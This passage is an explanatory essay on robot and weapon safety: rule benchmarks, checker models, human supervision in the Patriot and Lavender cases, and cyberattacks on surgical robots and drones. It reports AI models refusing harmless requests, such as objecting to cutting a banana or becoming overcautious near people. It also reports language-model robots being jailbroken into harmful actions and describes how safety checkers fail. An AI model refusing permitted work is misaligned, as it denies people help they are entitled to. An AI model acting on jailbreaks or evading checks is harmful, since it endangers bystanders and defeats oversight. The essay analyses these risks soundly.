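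A language model wrote and amended the generated rules. It invented a case in which a rule would give a bad result, rewrote the rule to handle that case, and repeated the process. For example, a robot that strictly obeyed Asimov's first law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which allows the operation.

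That amendment replaces a constraint with an objective, which is a drawback because a robot that only minimises total harm might operate on healthy people without their consent. Sermanet and colleagues warn that pursuing the goal of maximising the benefit to humanity could hurt individuals. Amending didn't always improve scores either. Ten rounds raised the average score on the normal and reversed tests from 68.7% to 81.3% for one set of 32 rules, but lowered it from 75.1% to 67.7% for Asimov's laws.

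Rules can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In a live demonstration, a model objected to someone cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

Jindal and colleagues later released a harder test, ASIMOV-2.0. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario about 92% of the time. They were worse at predicting the effects of actions. The best score was 74% for predicting whether an action would make an injury more or less likely, and 66% for predicting how serious the injury would be afterwards.

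The models did worst with limits specific to a robot's body. For example, the team might tell a model that each of its arms could lift 10 kg, then ask it to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the limit. After training on just 200 examples with worked reasoning, a robotics model broke the limits less often than any of the major models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

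The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot's other software. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). These tasks are closer to what a hospital attendant would have to do. But *ARC* (2026) points out that passing the test wouldn't certify a whole robot or settle what the robot may do in a particular building. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also prohibits using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare.

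### Refusal by the model or a check outside it

Researchers, including Barez and his colleagues, have made robots controlled by language models carry out harmful requests despite the models' safety training. This is the main reason to put a separate check between the model and the motors, like the ethical governor between a controller and a weapon.

Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a guarded module that would test each command against a constitution. They haven't built the whole system, but they tested a second model as a checker. They gave it seven dangerous driving commands, such as ignoring a stop sign, and assumed the main model was already compromised. With some constitutions, the checker caught all seven. But the test included no safe commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

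*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested six recent models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real robot arm, mostly involving household objects. In 9% to 77% of runs, the models caused harm or risked it, for example by carrying a knife over a person's hand. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. A filter that only prevents collisions would have allowed both actions.

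The team then added checks before the task, before each action and before steps that are hard to undo, such as pouring or opening the gripper. At each check, a separate model examines the camera images and gives a safety score s between 0 and 1. The robot may proceed only if

s > τ,

where τ is a threshold for that check. If the score for an action is too low, the planning model has to propose something else. The checks have to be fast. In early trials, a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, which would add more than three minutes to a task with ten checks, so the team switched to models that return only a score or a choice.

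With these checks, harm fell for all six models, and four caused none on the real robot. The robots still completed most of the tasks they had completed before. Thirteen physical tasks are too few to reveal rare failures, though. Some models also became overcautious when people were near the real arm, although they had handled similar scenes well in simulation. That would be a serious problem in a hospital, where a robot is rarely far from people.

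These checks are less independent than the circuit that engineers eventually added to the Therac-25. The planning model and the checking model use the same cameras and the same written policy, so a hidden object or a missing rule can defeat both. The checker also adds little protection if it accepts the same harmful but plausible orders as the planner. Using two models also increases mistaken refusals. If a planner refused 12% of harmless orders and a checker blocked 10% of the rest, together they would stop about 21%.

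A simple lock avoids shared errors of judgement because it doesn't interpret anything. Engineers can leave the skill of switching machines on and off out of a robot that only delivers water, or make the skill work on a life-support machine only after an authorised person scans a badge. Barez argues for protection that works even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Google DeepMind's models can stop a robot when they detect someone nearby, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so it can't replace a physical stop.

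Locks prevent only the harms engineers have thought of, and engineers are unlikely to write one for every risky combination of ordinary objects, such as a phone and a bowl of water. The model can refuse orders in far more situations, but its refusals are much less dependable. It therefore makes sense to put locks on the few skills that could quickly kill someone, and to rely on the model and a second checker for the rest.

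If someone tells the robot to ignore an emergency alarm, a lock or a checker that only blocks actions won't help, so the alarm should always go straight to the staff.

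## Whether human supervisors can stop the machine

When a robot's own checks fail, the last safeguard is often a person who can stop it. That person needs to understand what the robot is doing and what is in front of it, and needs enough time to decide. They also need a working control and the authority to use it without asking a superior. A stop button is useless if an enemy jams the radio link or the robot destroys it, as in Colonel Hamilton's story.

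A supervisor on the loop can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to judge + time for the command to take effect < time until the harm occurs.

Suppose a loitering munition picks a target, alerts its operator and begins an eight-second dive. The operator is supervising several drones.

| Seconds after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The operator notices the alert |
| 8 | The weapon hits the target |
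| 9 | The operator recognises the target as an ambulance |
| 10 | The operator presses stop |
| 11 | The command reaches the weapon's last position |

The operator judges the picture correctly and has full authority to stop the weapon and a working button to do it, but the command arrives three seconds late. If the weapon had to wait 12 seconds before diving, it would hit at 20 seconds and the command would arrive in time. But if three weapons sent alerts together and each decision after the first took seven seconds, the third command would arrive at 25 seconds, again too late.

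With a human in the loop, the weapon would wait for approval before firing. The same operator's slowness might let a real target escape, but it wouldn't cause the weapon to destroy the ambulance.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if its crew authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

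John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to trust it and changed its guidance after the war.

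On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so it appeared to be attacking the battery. The Tornado should have sent a coded signal identifying it as friendly, but its transmitter had failed. A press account of the Royal Air Force inquiry in the AI Incident Database adds that a power failure had also disabled the cockpit warning light, so the airmen didn't know. The aircraft was about a minute's flying time from the battery. The rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence, and the information they had supported doing so.

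Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. The next shootdown happened under this arrangement. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and with no real target at the false track, its missile shot down a US Navy F-18.

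In that case the supervisor had authority and a working control, but the control did something he didn't expect. Hawley thinks the launch crew probably never knew they had fired at an aircraft.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, put more of the blame on the system. It identified three shortfalls:

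- The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The board noted that allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions, while Patriot faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, which is only about one in every 20,000 flights but two of its 11 engagements, because it had so few legitimate targets. A crew that had learned to trust the system over thousands of uneventful hours would have had little practice at recognising its errors.

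The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less confident that this would work, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

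Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, asked in the Los Angeles Times report why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since the allies controlled the sky and almost any aircraft there was friendly. But a ban on shooting at aircraft wouldn't have saved either plane, because in both cases the system had reported a missile. Coyle also argued that if Patriot couldn't tell a missile from an aircraft, it needed much stricter rules on when to fire.

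The board called Patriot's automated missile defence a substantial success, judging that it had intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. After the second shootdown, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came.

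### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it's wrong. It may have affected the Patriot crews, but investigators can't tell from an accident what the crews would have decided without the software. In experiments, researchers can compare people's decisions with and without such software.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors trained in using AI, who were randomly divided into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%.

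*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect in a narrower task, in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
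| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a hospital needs the human check.

Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so part of each gap comes from losing useful help rather than from being misled. Recording people's own judgement before they receive advice separates the two effects. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers play a drone operator who had to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown pictures. Each person chose, heard a robot's opinion, and chose again. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their choice, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

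These volunteers weren't soldiers, and the pictures were deliberately hard to remember, so they had good reason to seek help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests a short introductory course could make supervisors worse, though the study didn't test training directly.

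Experts don't always defer to a machine's advice. When 24 intensive-care clinicians used a tool that showed them the AI Clinician's advice on sepsis, they often followed part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. They had time to think and had their own view of the patient. A supervisor who sees only the machine's label and has a few seconds to decide has much less basis for overruling it.

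### The Lavender target lists

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for attack. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, they described a list that at one point contained as many as 37,000 men in Gaza.

One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). He and others reportedly knew the system erred in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none. The military often attacked these men at home at night, when their families were present.

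Checking whether someone is male can't correct most of these errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would remove only the five women and leave the 95 wrongly marked men, so the share of wrong targets would fall only from 10% to 9.5%.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that it didn't use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. It also says that inclusion in the database can't be the only basis for identifying a person as a target.

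Later reporting contradicts part of the denial. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's systems for an investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Three of them said that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone numbers could raise the score.

According to the investigation, reviews of recommendations from Lavender and another system, the Gospel, could also take much longer than 20 seconds, from three minutes to five hours. But two people said that at the start of the war, the military cut the human intelligence required to corroborate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that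 the target was male.

These accounts can be partly reconciled, because the IDF's statement mostly describes what its rules require, while the witnesses describe what some staff did. A rushed unit could skip the independent check that the rules require for every target. The two sides still conflict over whether Lavender predicts membership, and the Post's detailed description of the score makes the IDF's "database" label look incomplete.

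Outsiders still can't establish how common the shortest reviews were. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak goes further than the evidence when he says that human supervisors spent at most 20 seconds on each target. The original report attributed that figure to one officer's own practice, and the range the Post reported doesn't fit a universal limit. The 10% error rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on how the military defined an error and which names it checked.

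Rehak's more important allegation is that the military lowered the score needed to become a target when aircraft were available and the day's targets had run out. If that's right, who counted as a fighter depended partly on how many bombers were available. A careful reviewer would then see weaker cases on the days when there was most pressure to approve them.

Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a claim can't allow for the software's known errors. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so commanders had good reason to ask whether a recommendation came from software.

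### When a surgeon takes over

A surgeon supervising a robot has some advantages over a weapons operator. The patient is in the same room, the surgeon knows the plan, and a stop command usually leaves time to decide what to do next.

A person can't react in time to stop a sudden wrong movement. Suppose a surgeon needs half a second to notice the error and react, and the robot takes another 85 milliseconds to respond, as Yee and colleagues' rabbit surgery robot does. At that robot's top speed of 50 mm/s, the instrument would travel about 29 mm before stopping. If an artery were 10 mm away, the instrument would reach it in a fifth of a second. At 5 mm/s, the instrument would travel only 3 mm before stopping. Human takeover therefore works against slow errors, such as a cut drifting away from the planned line, but speed limits and safety filters must handle sudden ones.

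Stopping the robot is also quicker than taking over from it, because a surgeon who takes over has to work out where the instruments are, what they are holding and which steps the robot has completed. If a clip is half closed on an artery, releasing it could cause the bleeding that the takeover was meant to prevent. A good handover would begin with the robot holding still, keeping any safe grip and showing its last completed step. The surgeon would then confirm control of each instrument before it moved.

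Researchers have measured how quickly people take back control from automation much more often in cars than in operating theatres. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to resume control, but study averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. These times don't transfer directly to surgery, where the person is already watching the work and the robot can usually pause, but the variation is a reason for designers not to assume one fixed reaction time, especially if the surgeon has turned to another screen.

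A surgeon who rarely operates by hand may also become worse at it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

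This was an observational study, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also measured skill at finding growths, not at cutting or stitching. But the drop is still worrying for surgeons who have to take over from a robot, because the robot will probably hand over the difficult cases. A surgeon who has watched a robot perform 100 routine operations may have to perform the hardest part of the next one. Hawley describes the same problem among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls.

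Hospitals could require surgeons to perform some operations by hand and practise takeovers on a simulator. Hawley warns that it is hard to use simulators to prepare people for the extreme situations where skilled intervention matters. If the robot is better at the routine work, manual practice also means worse care for the patients involved. Taking over isn't necessarily safer either, since the instruments in the rabbit operations strayed furthest while a person was steering.

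### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

Patriot's automatic mode was built for a special case, but the Pentagon now expects something similar to become more common. It approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not announce it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried the report.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It describes a future move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". According to the doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

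The quoted phrase could describe two arrangements. An AI system could initiate an action by proposing a target and waiting for approval, which would keep a human in the loop in the usual sense. It could also start the attack while a person watches, which would put the human on the loop. The word "monitoring" suggests the second.

A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the doctrine for future systems, because the official was describing current ones. The official didn't promise that the current practice would continue. The official also didn't define "critical", so a future policy could have a human approve a mission but not take part in decisions about individual attacks.

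The doctrine also cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking, that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, and that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply those guidelines. Existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't necessarily mean a person must approve each attack.

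In September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department partly because the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force.

### Whether speed makes approval impractical

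The case for letting machines start attacks is clearest in missile defence. Suppose 20 missiles will arrive within 60 seconds and one operator needs 10 seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve only six interceptions, so the other 14 missiles get through. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, accepts that defending against such mass attacks requires a high level of automation. Operators who trust the system too little can also cause deaths by stopping it from firing.

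Adding operators helps only if they can divide the targets without confusion. A commander could instead approve a class of attack in advance, such as interceptions of ballistic missiles in one sector for the next ten minutes. This lets a human decide while there is time. It works best when targets are easy to distinguish and few friendly aircraft are present, but it would not have protected the F-18 from a false track.

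The opposing case is that a person who monitors a fast system has little real control over it. The crew may not have time to check a target, and even if they do, they may accept a wrong label. Hawley calls reliable supervision of complex automation "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, and says that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. If something goes wrong, the person monitoring the system may be blamed, like the officer the Army board wanted to reprimand.

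This seems right about how people behave, but it doesn't show that every attack has to be fast. A missile has to be stopped before it hits, but there is usually no such deadline for attacking people on a list of suspected fighters, especially if the plan is to attack them at home. The Post reported that the IDF's targeting centre had about 300 soldiers in the early days of the war. If 300 people shared a list of 37,000 names and spent half an hour on each, the review would take each of them about 62 hours. They had other work, and some suspects might have moved or attacked someone in the meantime. But whether to accept a delay of a week or two is a choice about priorities, unlike a 60-second limit for stopping a missile.

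Defence against missiles may justify letting a system fire without approval for each shot, within narrow limits on where and when, while a human supervises and can stop it. People's status is much harder to recognise, so attacks on them should normally wait for approval from someone who has seen evidence other than the machine's score. If this slows a force's own operations, commanders have to accept the delay or say openly that they won't.

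Armed forces could also test whether supervisors actually catch errors. They could secretly add known errors to the reviewers' queue, such as a school with an outdated military label, and make sure that any a reviewer approved were removed before reaching a weapon. If reviewers caught 30 of 100, human review would be missing 70% of such errors. The test would have to include the usual workload and time pressure, since reviewers would probably do much better with fewer cases and more time. Hospitals could run the same test with simulated faults, as long as the robot was not operating on a patient.

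## Keeping hackers from taking over a robot

A stop button protects people only if the robot obeys the supervisor's commands and nobody else's. An intruder can interfere through the link that carries those commands, the robot's software, its sensors, or the hospital or military network it connects to. Nearly all the public evidence of such attacks comes from researchers who attacked robots with permission. There is no confirmed public case of an intruder injuring a patient by taking over a medical robot.

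### The command link

The RAVEN II is a research robot with two surgical arms that an operator controls from a console. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) at the University of Washington connected another computer to the network between the console and the robot. The operators were engineering students moving rubber blocks between pegs.

Delaying the commands increased the time three students took to finish the task from 33–65 seconds to 72–745 seconds. In another test, the team altered the commands on their way to the robot, sometimes inverting the arms' movements completely. All five students finished the task and adapted within about a second and a half, but a surgeon might cut something in that time. The students also knew that an attack might come, and some combinations of changes still made them drop blocks or move the arms out of the permitted area.

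The team also took over the robot completely, so that it ignored the person at the console. They could trigger its emergency stop after every reset, which would make an operation impossible. Both attacks worked because the robot accepted correctly formatted commands from any source. Bonaci and colleagues considered this an oversight that would be easy to fix.

Authentication lets the robot check who sent a command. The console and the robot share a secret key. The console uses the key to compute a short code from each command, then sends the command and the code together. The robot repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. If an intruder changes "move 2 mm" to "move 20 mm", the code no longer matches, and the intruder can't compute a new one without the key. The calculation also includes a number that changes with every command, so the robot rejects an old command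 if an intruder records it and sends it again.

Encryption scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them. It protects the patient's privacy, but doesn't by itself prove who sent a message. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the robot's traffic on an ordinary computer, the encryption used about 3 MB of extra memory and no noticeable extra processor time. They worried that encrypting all the video might slow it down too much, so they proposed authenticating every message as the minimum for any robot that someone steers over a public network.

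An intruder can still block or delay the surgeon's commands, because authentication doesn't ensure that messages arrive. Authentication also fails if someone steals the key. It doesn't stop a harmful order from the key's authorized holder either, because that order carries a valid code.

Insulin pumps have had a similar weakness. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how Jerome Radcliffe showed in 2011 that he could wirelessly make his own pump deliver the wrong dose. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled some of its older MiniMed pumps, which about 4,000 people in the US were using, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). Someone nearby could have connected to a pump and made it deliver too much insulin or none. The FDA knew of no reports of patient harm, according to its *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*.

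### The software and its updates

Medtronic couldn't fix those pumps with a software update, so patients had to replace them, which is a slow process. In January 2023, three and a half years after its first letter, the company wrote to customers about the problem again, according to the FDA's recall record. US law now requires makers of new connected medical devices to plan for fixing such flaws.

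A robot that accepts software updates might also accept software from an intruder. Manufacturers guard against this by signing their updates. The manufacturer uses a private key, which it never shares, to compute a signature from the new software. The robot holds a matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. If anyone changes even one character of the software, the check fails and the robot doesn't install it.

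A signature shows where software came from, but not whether it is safe. A manufacturer can sign a program that contains a serious flaw. The makers of the Therac-25, for example, surely would have signed its software. An intruder who breaks into the manufacturer's computers may also be able to get malicious software signed. A robot also has to refuse old versions of its software, because their signatures remain valid even after someone discovers a flaw in the software.

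Security flaws are probably becoming much easier to find, since OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Manufacturers can use such models to find flaws too. But a hospital may keep a surgical robot for a decade or more and can't install an update in the middle of an operation, so the robot may stay vulnerable long after a fix exists.

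Designers should assume that an intruder will eventually get into some of the software, and isolate the parts that could hurt someone. In 2015, two researchers showed the danger of not doing this by remotely breaking into a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fisher and colleagues report that the researchers adjusted the air conditioning, radio and windscreen wipers, then disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl. The unit they broke into was there for convenience and didn't need to control the car's speed.

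### Isolation on a military helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to isolate the critical software of military vehicles. Its researchers started with a small quadcopter, then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that weighs about two tonnes and can fly with or without a pilot.

DARPA first had a red team, a group of professional hackers, attack the original vehicles. The team had six weeks with the source code and documentation, and it took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed the operator's computer. The helicopter withstood the attack for less than an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The team could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

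The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer keeps it in the air. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the route and handles the camera. Originally, the mission computer ran all of this as one large program, so an intruder who got in through the camera could reach the rest of the program.

Boeing's engineers divided the program into separate compartments on top of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and equipment each program may use. The camera software could send data to the mission-management software but couldn't change that software or send commands to the flight computer.

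#### What the researchers proved

The compartments are only as good as the microkernel that enforces them, so researchers proved several things about seL4 mathematically and had a computer check every step:

- Its 10,000 lines of code do only what its specification allows.
- A program can't change data unless it has permission to.
- A program can't read another program's data without permission, apart from what it might infer from timing.
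- No program can gain more permissions than the system's access policy allows.

The project also verified parts of the helicopter's design. The helicopter can work with several ground stations, each with a different level of authority, and the researchers checked that it wouldn't act on a command that exceeded the sending station's authority. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme for DARPA, add that the team proved the correctness of the software that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area.

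The team proved that the quadcopter's software discards every message that is malformed or lacks authentication, and that any properly authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually take effect. The second result matters as much as the first, because software that discarded every message would block the owner as well as intruders.

#### What the attackers tried

The red team returned after each stage of the work with full access to the source code and design documents. In the second stage, DARPA also gave them administrator rights inside the compartment that ran the camera software. They could run any program there, so they started with the access a real intruder would have after breaking in.

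After six weeks, the attackers had not broken into either aircraft remotely, got out of the camera compartment or disrupted flight. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was in the air. They destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, malicious camera software tried to change its route, and a virus from an infected USB stick tried to spread through the mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the safety of the flight, and that the pilot never touched the controls.

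In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team concluded that the aircraft withstood most kinds of attack unusually well, even compared with hardened systems already in service. DARPA later invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter and reports that they failed too. This is weaker evidence, because the hackers at the conference had much less time than the red team's six weeks.

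#### What the proof left out

Most of the helicopter's software was not formally verified. The flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer separated it from the outside world. The network software and most of the tool that assembled the final system were also unverified. No single theorem covered the whole helicopter, so engineers had to argue informally that the verified parts fitted together.

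Proving that the compartments would stay isolated from each other took far less work than proving all of the helicopter's software correct would have. Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11. The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines, so proving all of it at the same rate would have taken about 96 person-years.

The proofs also rest on the assumptions that the hardware works correctly and that nobody can guess or break the cryptographic keys. The main tests excluded physical tampering, although the later tests included the infected USB stick. The researchers left out jamming because no software can stop someone from drowning out a radio signal.

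Such assumptions can be wrong. Fisher and colleagues describe CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) with a proof of correctness. Testers ran it on random programs and found errors only in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. They found none in the verified core after six years of computer time.

HACMS protects the commander's control over the helicopter, but does not stop the commander from misusing it. This is the most important omission for preventing harm, and it was deliberate. Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a military user might want to do.

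### False signals and the detectors that look for them

Verified software can still act on a false position. The helicopter's software would rely on sensor readings to keep it inside the permitted area. If false satellite signals shifted its apparent position by a kilometre, the helicopter could leave the area while the software still followed its rule.

In June 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security invited Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas to demonstrate spoofing, or sending false GPS signals, at White Sands, New Mexico. They repeatedly took over the satellite navigation of a small, hovering drone the university owned, SecurityWeek reported. The drone used civilian GPS signals. These aren't encrypted, Statesman's *UT Researchers Demonstrate Vulnerability of Civilian Drones to Hacking* (2012) explains, so the drone's receiver couldn't distinguish the false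 signals from the real ones.

Iran claimed to have captured a US surveillance drone this way in 2011. Iran did have the drone, but a malfunction or the loss of its radio link could also have brought it down. Inside GNSS called the capture "something of a mystery" because neither the CIA, which operated the drone, nor the Pentagon had explained it. The Texas test doesn't confirm Iran's claim, since military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake.

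A drone can compare its satellite position with readings from its other sensors. If it flies at 20 metres per second and its position jumps 500 metres in one second, the software can safely reject the new position. A small error that grows slowly is harder to detect, because motion sensors also drift. Cameras that recognise landmarks help by day over familiar ground, but much less at night or over the sea.

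#### Predicting what a command will do

Surgical robots need similar checks, because false commands can come from inside the robot. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) showed that malicious software in the control system could wait for a critical moment in an operation before interfering. Authentication on the link wouldn't help, because the software changes the surgeon's command after it arrives.

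Their detector predicts the physical effect of each command before it reaches the motors. It uses a model of the motors and joints to calculate where the arm would be one step later, and raises an alarm if

|predicted next position − current position| > limit.

Suppose a robot receives 1,000 commands a second and the detector's limit is 0.1 mm of movement per command. The detector would catch a command that moved the instrument 2 mm. It would allow commands of 0.05 mm, which add up to an ordinary surgical speed of 50 mm/s. But if every command in one second moved the instrument 0.05 mm in the wrong direction, the instrument would end up 50 mm from where the surgeon wanted it. The detector only limits sudden jerks, so the robot still needs a safety filter around the artery.

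Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, measured how small an error such detectors can find. They added false data to recordings from a real RAVEN II, partly using a simulation of how the arm would respond. They then tested two simple checks, one that compares the arm's reported position with the position the controller asked for, and another that compares the arm's movement with the force of its motors. They treated 1 mm as the largest acceptable error at the instrument's tip.

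| False data | Better of the two checks | Smallest error it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Position the controller asks for | Requested against reported position | 2.85 mm |
| Motor force | Requested against reported position | 0.53 mm |
| Reported position | Movement against motor force | 0.81 mm |

A false request is the hardest attack to detect because the arm carries it out, so its reported position soon matches the request. It would be even harder to detect on a more precise robot.

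The team also trained a program to look for tampering in stretches of data lasting about a quarter of a second. It could detect a sudden error of 0.14 mm in false position reports. If the error built up gradually over the same period, the program could detect it only once it reached 1.3 mm, which is more than the acceptable limit.

These figures overstate how well the program would work as an alarm. An error counted as found if the program, comparing a clean stretch of data with an altered one, rated the altered one as more suspicious 90% of the time. A working alarm has to judge each stretch by itself. With 15,850 stretches an hour, wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones would produce about 160 false alarms an hour. Zhang and colleagues found no setting at which their program could detect false position reports with an acceptable level of false alarms.

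The program could not detect very slow errors. Even without an attack, the robot's reported position for one joint drifted by 0.8° over six hours under load because its cables stretched. To distinguish this drift from tampering, the team needed a separate sensor and a comparison over several hours. An intruder who understood the comparison could still defeat it by falsifying two readings consistently.

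Detecting attacks matters more as robots do more by themselves. A surgeon who is steering may see the instrument go the wrong way, but an autonomous controller that receives a false position will try to correct it by moving the instrument.

### Hospital and military networks

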